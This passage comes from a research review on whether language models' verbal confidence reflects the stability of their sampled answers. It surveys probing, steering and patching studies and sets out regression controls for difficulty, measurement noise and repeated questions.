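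In some settings, probes of a model's hidden states predict its success better than a classifier that uses only the question's words. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used both methods to predict whether two Qwen 2.5 mathematics models would solve a problem. On GSM8K, pre-answer probes had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 for the word-based classifier. On AIME, however, the word-based classifier was better than the probe at predicting whether the 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer would be correct (0.84 compared with 0.77).

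A probe that beats a text baseline may still be detecting general difficulty. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) trained a probe to predict the entropy of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, and the probe's predictions rose steadily with the official difficulty levels of mathematics problems. This suits the researchers, who want a difficulty signal, but it is a confound when testing whether the model can read its own state. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline with four simple features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every pre-answer probe when tested on a different kind of problem.

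Probes applied after the model answers need to be compared with baselines that use the answer's text. The same study found that text features such as length and completeness predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 for a 4-billion-parameter model, while probes on its hidden states reached 0.82 to 0.84. The model's failures were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text.

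Other measures of uncertainty can also match a probe:

- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Its probe beat a bag-of-words classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but beat a baseline fitted to the model's entropy by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.14.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a probe of the question predicted correct medical answers 6 to 11 AUROC points better than agreement among samples. For Llama 3 8B, it only tied with asking the model whether its answer was true and reading the probability of "True".
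- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gave its baseline the agreement among four samples, along with their length, token probabilities and entropy. A probe that read the model's reasoning before it stated an answer added nothing measurable.

A probe that only matches these measures can still save the computation needed for sampling. But its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it states its confidence.

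### Uncertainty partway through a solution

The spread of a model's possible answers changes as it works through a problem. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tracked these changes in Llama 3.2 3B. At each token of a solution, they substituted likely alternatives, had the model finish the solution many times, and tallied the final answers to estimate how likely each answer still was.

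In one problem, a shop makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the question is what it would make at 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. Llama had a good chance of reaching that answer until the 114th token, when it wrote "loss". After that, nearly every continuation ended in a 3% loss.

Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this distribution of answers from the hidden state at each token. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the true one. On ten algebra problems, the probes' average error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for giving every answer the same probability.

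Zur and colleagues then had another model, Gemma 2 2B, read the same text, and trained probes on its hidden states. The error was 0.19. Most of the information about what Llama was likely to answer was therefore available from the text, but Llama's own states predicted it somewhat better. Privileged access would produce that gap, but it could also arise because Gemma is a smaller model and may understand the algebra less well. And because the probes were tested on held-out tokens, a probe could do well partly by learning from neighbouring tokens in the same solution.

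They also tried to push Llama towards a chosen answer by adding a steering vector to its hidden states. The vector was the difference between the average state in solutions that reached that answer and the average in solutions that didn't. In the book problem, steering towards the right answer worked fairly well before "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across tokens, steering success correlated with the probability that Llama would reach the target answer without steering (0.57, with an average correlation of 0.64 over four problems). The researchers had picked problems on which Llama was undecided, so it is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary questions.

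### How Gemma produces a stated confidence

To test what a model's stated confidence depends on, which none of these probes does, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the stated confidence changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, their employer.

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether Gemma works out its confidence only when prompted for it, or forms it as soon as the answer ends and retrieves it later. Gemma first answered trivia questions at temperature 0. A second prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and a request to rate the answer with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

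They compared four positions in the prompt: the colon just before the answer, the line break just after it, the token after that line break (as a control), and the final colon, where Gemma gives its rating. The request for a confidence rating comes after the line break, so Gemma hasn't processed it at that point. But the prompt's opening line mentions an answer Gemma gave earlier, which might hint at an evaluation.

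**Steering.** They averaged the hidden states of 25 correct answers with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this vector at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering the control token had no effect.

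In a patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other trials drove Gemma's confidence down to the lowest label. Restoring the original state at a single position and layer, the line break at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none.

The opposite test, noising, left the answer alone and replaced only the state at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence trials. This changed some of the ratings. The same replacement at the control token made no difference.

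The model's state at a line break might encode the answer's content instead of confidence in it. To test this, researchers moved that state from one question to another. Moving it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the second question's rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings, which change the content but not the confidence.

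Attention lets a model's state at one token draw on earlier tokens, and attention blocking cuts the link between chosen tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a link to the control token. Cutting the final colon's links to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. But cutting the line break's links to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

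Together, these results suggest that Gemma gathers information from the answer at the line break, stores a form of confidence there, and then passes it to the final colon. Gemma doesn't seem to re-evaluate the question and answer when it processes the request.

The line break isn't the only route, though. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the final colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. When Kumaran and colleagues cut every later token off from the last token of the answer, half of the ratings changed. When they left only the line break's link open, 20% changed, so that link carried much of the information. They describe the stored confidence as the main pathway but not the only one.

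Interventions can also give misleading results if they put a model into a state it would never normally reach. Kumaran and colleagues report that theirs stayed within the natural range, but in their figures the stronger steering went slightly outside it. Its cosine similarity to the original state was 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of natural pairs were above about 0.997. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the changes in ratings, because steering moved the control token just as far without changing them.

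The main pattern also held with a 0–100 scale, mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering was weaker in Qwen. In Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked but noising didn't. By the end of Magistral's reasoning trace, its hidden states already contained nearly as much information about the coming rating as those at the line break, which could have made up for the information lost to noising.

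### Before the answer, and beyond token probability

Steering, patching and noising Gemma's internal state at the colon before the answer all failed to change its stated confidence. This state directly produces the first token of the answer, so the result suggests that stated confidence doesn't come directly from the signals that determine the answer. But the second prompt already contained the answer, so the experiment can't rule out an indirect route, in which a model's uncertainty affects which answer it gives and the answer then affects its stated confidence.

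Kumaran and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in stated confidence they could predict from token probabilities and from hidden states. Three of their figures are easy to confuse:

| Share of variance | Predicted from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Six measures of the answer's token probabilities | Everything these measures predict together |
| 38% | The post-answer state at layer 40 | What the state adds to the six measures |
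| About 75% | The post-answer state alone | Everything the state predicts |

The six measures are the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, plus the log-probabilities of the first and last tokens. A regression on the six measures and the hidden state predicted about 48%. The 38% is the difference between that figure and the result of a regression on the six measures alone.

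The 75% comes from a separate comparison with the pre-answer state, which predicted only about 20%. Both analyses used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to reduce overfitting. The 38% analysis used a fixed penalty, while the 75% analysis tuned it, which probably explains why the state alone predicted more than the state and the six measures together. The 75% isn't necessarily the share that token probabilities can't explain, since the two signals may overlap.

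Readable information isn't always information that the model uses. The control token's state also predicted stated confidence well, yet changing it had no effect.

The choice of comparison is the main limit on what the study shows about answer stability. The six measures describe one wording of the answer, which can be improbable even if the meaning is perfectly stable. The stored signal could therefore follow stability closely and still have little to do with token probability. It could equally reflect how familiar the answer looks, or how well such answers usually fit such questions. Kumaran and colleagues didn't sample repeated answers, so their study shows where Gemma stores a signal that affects its stated confidence, but not whether that signal tracks stability.

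### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model could also represent its chance of success but not use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that this is why models state poorly calibrated confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that was correct from the model's state at the end of the prompt. When they grouped questions by accuracy, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in the base version of Qwen. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a problem without solving it. Both probes worked, but their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means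 the same direction.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two probes read different information. Qwen's hidden states have about 3,500 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. Two probes can also make the same predictions from different directions. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second make identical predictions, even though their directions are at right angles.

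Miao and Ungar recognised part of this problem and also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets (79°). This test still compares directions, not predictions. The accuracy probe was also trained to predict correctness, so a stable wrong answer counted as a failure. So even if the two probes were completely separate, that wouldn't show that stated confidence is separate from stability.

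The researchers also report an effect they call "reasoning contamination". For each type of prompt, they compared the direction from low to high confidence in the model's hidden states with the direction from low to high accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. The researchers read the hidden states before the model had written anything, so reasoning text can't have caused the reversal. The cause may be the instruction to solve the problem or some other difference between the prompts.

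The steering results show more clearly that a model's stated confidence can be changed by altering its internal activations. Adding a confidence direction raised Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. Using the accuracy probe to choose a different steering strength for each problem reduced the ECE from 35 points to 3 for Mistral, from 15 to 4 for Llama and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. So the information needed for better calibration was available before the answer, but an external probe supplied the target, and the model didn't have to find or use the information itself.

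### Circuits that raise the number

Confidence can also change when the model turns its internal state into a number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B that raise this number. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before it produced the rating, they measured its average score for high ratings, such as 90, minus its average score for low ones, such as 10.

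They took questions that the model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. To find the circuit, they used only the cases where this sharply lowered the confidence measure, and traced which connections inside the model accounted for the drop.

Less than 0.6% of the connections were enough to reproduce roughly 70% or more of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the original signal. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. This suggests that at least part of a small model's overconfidence comes from a compact mechanism that doesn't depend much on the subject.

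However, "overconfidence" may not be quite the right word, because in these cases the model favoured its own wrong answer over the truth. If it would give that answer in every sample, its high rating matches the answer's stability, even though it is badly calibrated. The circuit may then carry an ordinary preference for the model's own answer, not just a bias towards high numbers. Zhao and colleagues state that their measure tracks verbal confidence, not the model's underlying uncertainty, so it can't separate these possibilities.

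Weakening the circuit improved calibration, but the intervention with the lowest ECE didn't have the best Brier score. On PopQA, replacing the outputs of Llama's ten main components with averages cut its ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering gave a higher ECE, 0.06, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The full replacement probably removed some of the difference between Llama's confidence ratings for right and wrong answers, along with its excess confidence.

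### Direct readout or second evaluation?

Researchers who study human decisions disagree about where confidence comes from, and Kumaran and colleagues apply the same debate to language models. On a first-order account, confidence comes directly from the signals that produced the answer. On a second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, in which the model uses partly different information.

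The two accounts predict different links between confidence and stability. In the earlier example, a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A direct readout would give this answer high confidence because the signals behind it are strong. A second evaluation could give it low confidence if, for example, processing the finished answer led the model to retrieve the fact that Australia's parliament is in Canberra. The stated confidence would then track stability less closely but be more useful to the reader. A second evaluation can also inflate confidence. People often become more confident in an option because they have chosen it, and Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence of a similar bias in language models.

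Kumaran and colleagues favour the second-order account, because token probabilities predicted so little of Gemma's stated confidence and changes just before the answer had no effect. Neither result rules out the possibility that the model reads its confidence from a richer set of the signals that produce the answer. Those signals may include how its probability spreads over different meanings, which the six measures don't capture. The regression also tested only linear relationships. The changes just before the answer were made at the colon, where the model produces only the first token, but a longer answer also depends on the states at later tokens. Steering the first answer token had no effect. Steering the last one did, but they set that position aside because it mixes the answer's content with any judgment about it.

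Miao and Ungar's results are consistent with a second evaluation, but also with a learned habit of stating high numbers. Zhao and colleagues' cases look more like a readout, since the model's confidence fell when a correct answer replaced the one it had chosen.

A more direct test is to compare right and wrong answers that are equally stable. If confidence depends only on stability, the model should be equally confident in both. A model that is reliably less confident in the wrong answers must be using other information. The small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues provides tentative evidence of this, but three extra samples per question are too few to establish that two answers are equally stable.

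## Regression controls for testing the link

Comparing right and wrong answers that are equally stable shows whether confidence depends on anything besides stability. To test whether confidence depends on stability at all, researchers need to compare answers that differ in stability but are alike in everything else that could affect confidence. Sampled answers rarely differ in stability alone, so researchers have to control for the other differences with a regression.

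### Removing difficulty from a correlation

Suppose that over many questions, a model's stated confidence has a correlation of 0.45 with the stability of its answers. Confidence and stability each have a correlation of −0.6 with question difficulty. If they were related only through difficulty, their correlation would be (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36. Difficulty alone could therefore produce most of the 0.45.

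The partial correlation measures what is left. It is the correlation between the parts of confidence (C) and stability (S) that a straight-line prediction from difficulty (D) can't account for:

partial r = (r(C,S) − r(C,D) × r(S,D)) / √((1 − r(C,D)²)(1 − r(S,D)²))

In the example, this is 0.09/0.64, or 0.14. Confidence and stability share about 20% of their variance before controlling for difficulty, and about 2% after.

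A correlation in real data can shrink in the same way. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) asked models including Claude, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick about famous and obscure subjects. Their confidence correlated with the subject's fame (0.305), but all of the correlation came from the gap between the two groups, with ratings of about 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence and fame were essentially uncorrelated (−0.005). Confidence correlated only weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the particular fact beforehand.

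Researchers can set the difficulty directly in some experiments, but they must estimate it for trivia questions. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used perceptual tasks, such as judging differences in contrast, in which the strength of the stimulus controls how hard the judgment is. Among stimuli of similar strength, answers with higher confidence were still more likely to be right. However, this confidence was measured from the model's internal scores for its answers, not from its words.

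### A model for each sampled answer

A partial correlation uses one pair of numbers per question, but a model can give several answers to a question and rate each one differently. Zhang and colleagues' regressions, with one row per setting, couldn't use those differences either. A regression with one row per answer can. For sampled answer j to question i:

Cᵢⱼ = a + b₁S̄ᵢ + b₂(Sᵢⱼ − S̄ᵢ) + b₃Dᵢ + b₄ log Lᵢⱼ + b₅Pᵢ + tᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

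C is stated confidence, a is a constant and e is the unexplained variation. Confidence, stability, difficulty and the probe score all run from 0 to 1.

| Term | What it measures | What the coefficient means |
|---|---|---|
| S̄ᵢ | Mean stability of the answers sampled for the question | b₁, the between-question slope: how much confidence rises from questions with less stable answers to questions with more stable ones |
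| Sᵢⱼ − S̄ᵢ | How much more or less stable this answer is than that mean | b₂, the within-question slope: how much confidence rises from a rarer answer to a more common one |
| Dᵢ | Difficulty, as the share of other models that get the question wrong | b₃: negative if the model is less confident on generally hard questions |
| log Lᵢⱼ | Logarithm of the answer's length | b₄: doubling the length changes confidence by 0.69 × b₄ |
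| Pᵢ | A probe's prediction of mean stability from the pre-answer state | b₅: how confidence changes with the probe score when measured stability is equal |
| tᵢ | Problem type | A separate average level of confidence for each type |
| uᵢ | Question effect | Anything else that raises or lowers confidence in every answer to the question, such as a familiar topic |

Each coefficient describes a comparison in which the other terms are equal. If b₁ is 0.3, a question whose mean stability is 20 points higher gets 6 points more confidence than another question of the same difficulty, length, probe score and type.

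The regression splits stability into between-question and within-question terms because their slopes can differ greatly. If a language model states more confidence on easier questions but rates every answer to a question equally, its within-question slope is zero. A single stability term would blend the two slopes, and the positive result could be mistaken for evidence that the model's confidence distinguishes between answers to the same question.

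If the regression gives each question its own free constant, the constants absorb everything that is the same for all answers to a question, including mean stability, difficulty, the probe score and problem type. This leaves only b₂ and b₄ to estimate. To estimate the other coefficients, researchers have to use a multilevel model, which treats the question effects as random draws around zero. Length varies both between and within questions, so it needs the same split as stability.

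### The 7-in-10 answer and the 3-in-10 answer

Suppose a model names Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan in 7 of 10 samples and Almaty in 3, so the answers have stabilities of 70% and 30%. If the model states 80% confidence after Astana and 70% after Almaty, its confidence rises by 10 points for a 40-point rise in stability, which is a within-question slope of 0.25. The slope would be 1 if confidence rose by as much as stability, and 0 if the model gave the same rating after either answer.

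Both answers follow the same question, so they share its topic, its difficulty and the model's pre-answer state. These factors can't explain the difference in confidence, even if researchers measured them badly or not at all, which is the main advantage of this comparison over any between-question control. But a slope of zero wouldn't prove that confidence is unrelated to uncertainty, because a model whose confidence depended only on its pre-answer state would give both answers the same rating.

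In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) examined how much a model's stated confidence depends on its answer. They collected up to 30 different answers to each TriviaQA question and used the printed options for multiple-choice questions. For each answer, they recorded the probability that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to every possible confidence rating, such as the digits 0 to 9. They compared these probabilities for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Most divergences were close to zero, and they concluded that confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

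Seo and colleagues treat a divergence of up to 0.1 as similar, which limits what their test can show. Suppose a model gives one answer a 9 with 90% probability and another a 9 with 60% probability, and otherwise gives each a 5. The average ratings are 8.6 and 7.4, but the divergence is only 0.06. A model that rates almost everything 9 will also have divergences near zero.

More importantly for the link with stability, Seo and colleagues removed duplicate answers and didn't sort the pairs by how often the model gave each answer. A question with one common answer and nine rare ones has 9 pairs that include the common answer and 36 pairs of rare answers, which should get similar ratings. The few pairs with large divergences could be the ones in which stability differs most.

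Seo and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, teaching them to be more confident in the right one. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 for Llama and from 0.53 to 0.77 for Gemma. Replacing the answer with padding made the trained models much less confident, whereas the untrained models had stayed highly confident without an answer. Models can therefore learn to take the answer into account. It isn't clear whether they learned to follow correctness or stability, because the right answers were probably also more stable. The training questions were ones that the model got right at temperature 0, and the wrong answers were random samples.

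Comparing two wrong answers avoids that problem. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that, on trivia questions a model got wrong, the model stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's. A model is presumably more likely to repeat its own answer, so this is tentative evidence of a small positive slope. However, familiar wording might explain the difference instead. Confidence in a correct answer was 11.4 points higher when the answer was written in its standard form rather than as a listed alias, and the standard form was also much closer to how the models wrote the answer. Researchers should therefore compare answers that differ in meaning but are worded equally naturally.

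Within-question comparisons of right and wrong answers also show small differences. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) drew 30 answers per question from nine Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models of 2 to 123 billion parameters. They paired every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question. The right answer had the higher stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, in 56.1% of pairs, and the figure was 62.3% when confidence was measured as the probability the model assigned to judging its answer correct. A yes-or-no rating did worst on this comparison, at 52.2%, although it had the lowest calibration error of all the methods they tried. Their formula, as printed, gives no credit for ties, so chance may not be exactly 50%.

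Token probabilities have the same weakness. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models on mathematics and science questions. All four of their token-based measures separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question results were close to chance.

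Researchers can also check whether a model's confidence ratings for all the different answers to one question add up to 100%, as the answers' stabilities do. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give an example of a model that fails this check, stating 90% confidence that a person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that the year was 1990. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's, so a fair comparison presents every answer in the same role.

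### Choosing the controls

The regression should control for question difficulty using other models' error rates. Whenever the tested model's usual answer is right, its accuracy on the question equals that answer's stability, so controlling for its own accuracy would remove much of the effect the regression is meant to detect. Other models' error rates avoid this problem, though they work best if those models come from different families and don't share the tested model's training.

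Error rates don't show whether a question makes models hesitate. If every model confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the question counts as very hard even though it doesn't make models hesitate. Adding the other models' average stability on each question lets the regression also account for how much the question tends to make a model's answers vary.

Unlike an ordinary control, correctness changes what the regression tests. Including it shifts the test from whether confidence follows stability across all answers to whether it does so among answers that are equally right or wrong. Both results are worth reporting, but a model that becomes less confident after detecting a mistake may do well on one test and badly on the other.

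Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, show that a model's predictions of its own accuracy can follow its consistency more closely than its accuracy, or the reverse. They trained ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, and read out the predictions with a probe. They measured consistency as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical topics and tested it on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

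The medical predictions were far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Even training aimed at accuracy had taught the model to predict its own consistency. Before training, the models' verbal confidence correlated only 0.04 with accuracy, so the result after training shows what a model can learn to predict but doesn't show what ordinary verbal confidence measures.

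Length and the pre-answer state may each be a confounder or part of the mechanism, so researchers need to report results with and without controlling for them. Suppose b₁ falls from 0.30 to 0.05 when the probe score enters the regression. The model may base its confidence on the state that the probe reads, in which case controlling for the probe score removes the link being tested. Or the state may reflect general difficulty, which separately affects confidence and stability. The regression gives the same output in both cases. A probe trained to predict stability is also effectively a second measure of stability, so the probe score and the stability term will overlap in the variation they explain. Kumaran and colleagues faced a similar overlap when they divided the variance in Gemma's confidence between token probabilities and hidden states.

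A problem-type term allows only average confidence to differ between types. To let the link between stability and confidence differ too, the regression needs interactions, which multiply each stability term by the type. If the within-question slope is 0.25 for trivia and the interaction for mathematics is −0.20, the slope for mathematics is 0.05. Researchers should test the interaction directly, because a significant slope for trivia and a non-significant one for mathematics don't show that the two slopes differ.

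### Can another model predict the stability as well?

Even a positive within-question slope doesn't establish that a model has privileged access to its own stability. Another model might also rate "Astana" as more plausible than "Almaty", and its ratings might then follow the tested model's stability only because the two models judge plausibility similarly. Comparing the tested model's own report with a peer's can test this.

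Researchers have tested whether models know other things about themselves better than other models do, with mixed results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model trained on facts about its own behaviour predicted its responses to new prompts better than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a similar design, training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found no advantage when models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, predicted which of their own and each other's answers were correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

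The choice of peer model affects the result. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal processing better than other models could, but that other models did better the more they resembled the target. A closely related peer is therefore a stricter test than a much weaker one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues for a baseline that uses other models' actual behaviour, because a peer learning from limited training examples may fail just for lack of data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

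None of these tests used answer stability as the target, but the design carries over easily. Models A and B both rate the answers that A sampled, without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers fit

stability of A's answer = c₀ + c₁ × A's rating + c₂ × B's rating

If c₁ is near zero, B's rating already contains everything useful in A's. The researchers then repeat the test with B's answers. If A's ratings predict both models' stability better than B's do, A may just be a better judge of questions. If the models have privileged access, there should be a crossover, with each model's ratings predicting its own stability better than the other's ratings do. The crossover will be easiest to detect on questions where the two models' stabilities differ. Ashuach and colleagues found overlap between models, so researchers may have to look for such questions deliberately.

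### Noise in stability and in the controls

Ten samples measure stability with error, and the error flattens the slope. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects true differences:

reliability = V / (V + E/k)

The reliability of measured agreement is V/(V + E/k), where V is the variance of true agreement p across questions, E is the average of p(1 − p), and k is the number of samples per question. If true agreement has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.05, the average of p² is 0.49 + 0.05 = 0.54, so E is 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16. With ten samples, the reliability is 0.05/0.066, or about 0.76. In a regression on stability alone, a true slope of 0.40 would then be estimated at about 0.30. Raising the reliability to 0.90 takes 29 samples.

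Noise can also create a false difference between problem types. If agreement on a second type has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of only 0.01, ten samples give a reliability of 0.56. The same true slope of 0.40 would then be estimated as about 0.22, so the link would look weaker for that type.

Researchers can correct most of the flattening that sampling noise causes in the slope by measuring stability in two separate batches of answers. The errors in one batch are independent of the errors in the other, so the covariance between the two measurements reflects only true differences in stability. Dividing the covariance between confidence and one measurement by the covariance between the two measurements gives an estimate of the slope without the flattening.

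Noise in a control variable is more harmful, because it can make a link appear where none exists. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated data, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, the false link was statistically significant 92% of the time.

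An unreliable measure of difficulty can also leave a correlation between confidence and stability that difficulty fully explains. Suppose true difficulty has a correlation of −0.6 with both confidence and stability and fully explains their correlation of 0.36. If the researchers' difficulty score has a reliability of 0.5, its correlations with confidence and stability are only about −0.42. The partial correlation controlling for that score is then (0.36 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.22, although controlling for true difficulty would give zero.

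The partial correlation of 0.14 in the opening example is just as fragile, since it would disappear if the difficulty scores had a reliability of 0.8. Scores based on the error rates of ten other models, with one answer each, can easily be less reliable than that. If failure rates across questions have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.05, and the models' errors on a given question are independent, the reliability is again 0.76.

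When the difficulty score is unreliable, more data makes a false link more likely to appear. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a study with 30,000 observations would find a false effect 76% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Language models can produce that many observations in an afternoon. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for each measure's unreliability. Researchers can also repeat the regression with several assumed reliabilities for the difficulty score and report how low the reliability would have to be for the link to vanish.

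### Ceilings, ordered scores and repeated questions

The narrow range of confidence scores remains a problem in recent models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing authors' ages. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, and Claude Fable 5's averaged 68 with a standard deviation of 7.0. Average confidence differed between models by up to 26 points, so a regression that pooled the models would mostly reflect differences between them. Each model needs its own regression, or at least its own constant and slopes.

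Confidence scores may also be only ordinal, which means that their order is meaningful but the distances between them aren't. *Small is beautiful*, a paper on research methods in psychology, warns that this is true of many psychological measurements. The step from 90% to 100% may represent a much larger change in a model than the step from 50% to 60%. An ordered logistic regression allows for this:

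P(rating is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τₖ − η))

Here η is the sum of the predictors from the item-level model, and the regression estimates a threshold τₖ between each rating and the next. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, but they can't correct for a ceiling effect. If a model always states 100% on a problem type, the slope for that type will be zero.

Repeated answers to one question also provide less information than the same number of independent answers. Suppose a table has 5,000 rows, with ten answers to each of 500 questions. If confidence ratings for the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the table provides only as much information about average confidence as about 610 independent rows, or 5,000/(1 + 9 × 0.8). Treating all the rows as independent would make the error bars for the between-question slope nearly three times too narrow. A bootstrap that resamples whole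 questions, with all their answers, corrects this error. Ding used one to check the correlations between agreement and correctness, and all twelve stayed above zero.

The within-question slope has a different limit, since only questions with at least two different answers contribute to it. Leading models' answers hardly varied on the law school admission test described earlier, so only two questions per model would remain. Using harder questions would solve this, but the result would then apply only to questions on which the model is unsure.

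### A nested comparison on reasoning traces

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, give an example of how to test whether verbal confidence adds information. In a nested comparison, researchers fit a regression with and without one predictor and check whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on medical, science and general questions, with five reasoning traces per question. They used three groups of predictors:

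- Coverage records whether a separately prompted model's list of candidate answers includes the right one, according to a judge model. It works as a measure of the question's difficulty.
- Geometry records how close the reasoning text comes in meaning to one of the candidates, and how far the five answers agree.
- Verbalisation summarises the model's five confidence ratings from 0 to 100.

Coverage improved the regression in all 18 combinations of test, model and candidate list. Geometry improved it in 16 and verbalisation in only 6. The median AUROC was 0.80 without verbal confidence and 0.78 with it. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also removed the part of each predictor that other models' difficulty could explain, which left AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.72.

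These regressions predict whether the answer was right, so they don't test whether verbal confidence follows stability. They could even make a model whose confidence does follow stability appear unfaithful. Geometry already includes the agreement among answers, so if verbal confidence matched that agreement exactly, adding verbal confidence to the regression would not improve its predictions.

Another analysis in the paper is more informative about stability, because it compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers. For some of Gemini's and Claude's errors, no sample reached the right answer, while for others at least one did but was outvoted. The researchers paired errors of the two kinds. In 80% to 94% of pairs, agreement was higher for the error with no right sample, partly because an outvoted right answer rules out unanimity. Stated confidence was higher for that error in only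 38% to 55% of pairs. So among errors, large differences in stability went with little or no consistent difference in stated confidence. Each test had only about 200 questions, and even fewer errors.

### A protocol, and what each explanation predicts

Researchers should fix their choices before running a full test of the link, because there are enough choices to produce a positive result by trial and error.

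1. Choose questions with one right answer from at least two problem types. Include many on which the tested model and other models perform differently.
2. Sample answers at a stated temperature and group them by meaning. Keep one natural wording of each.
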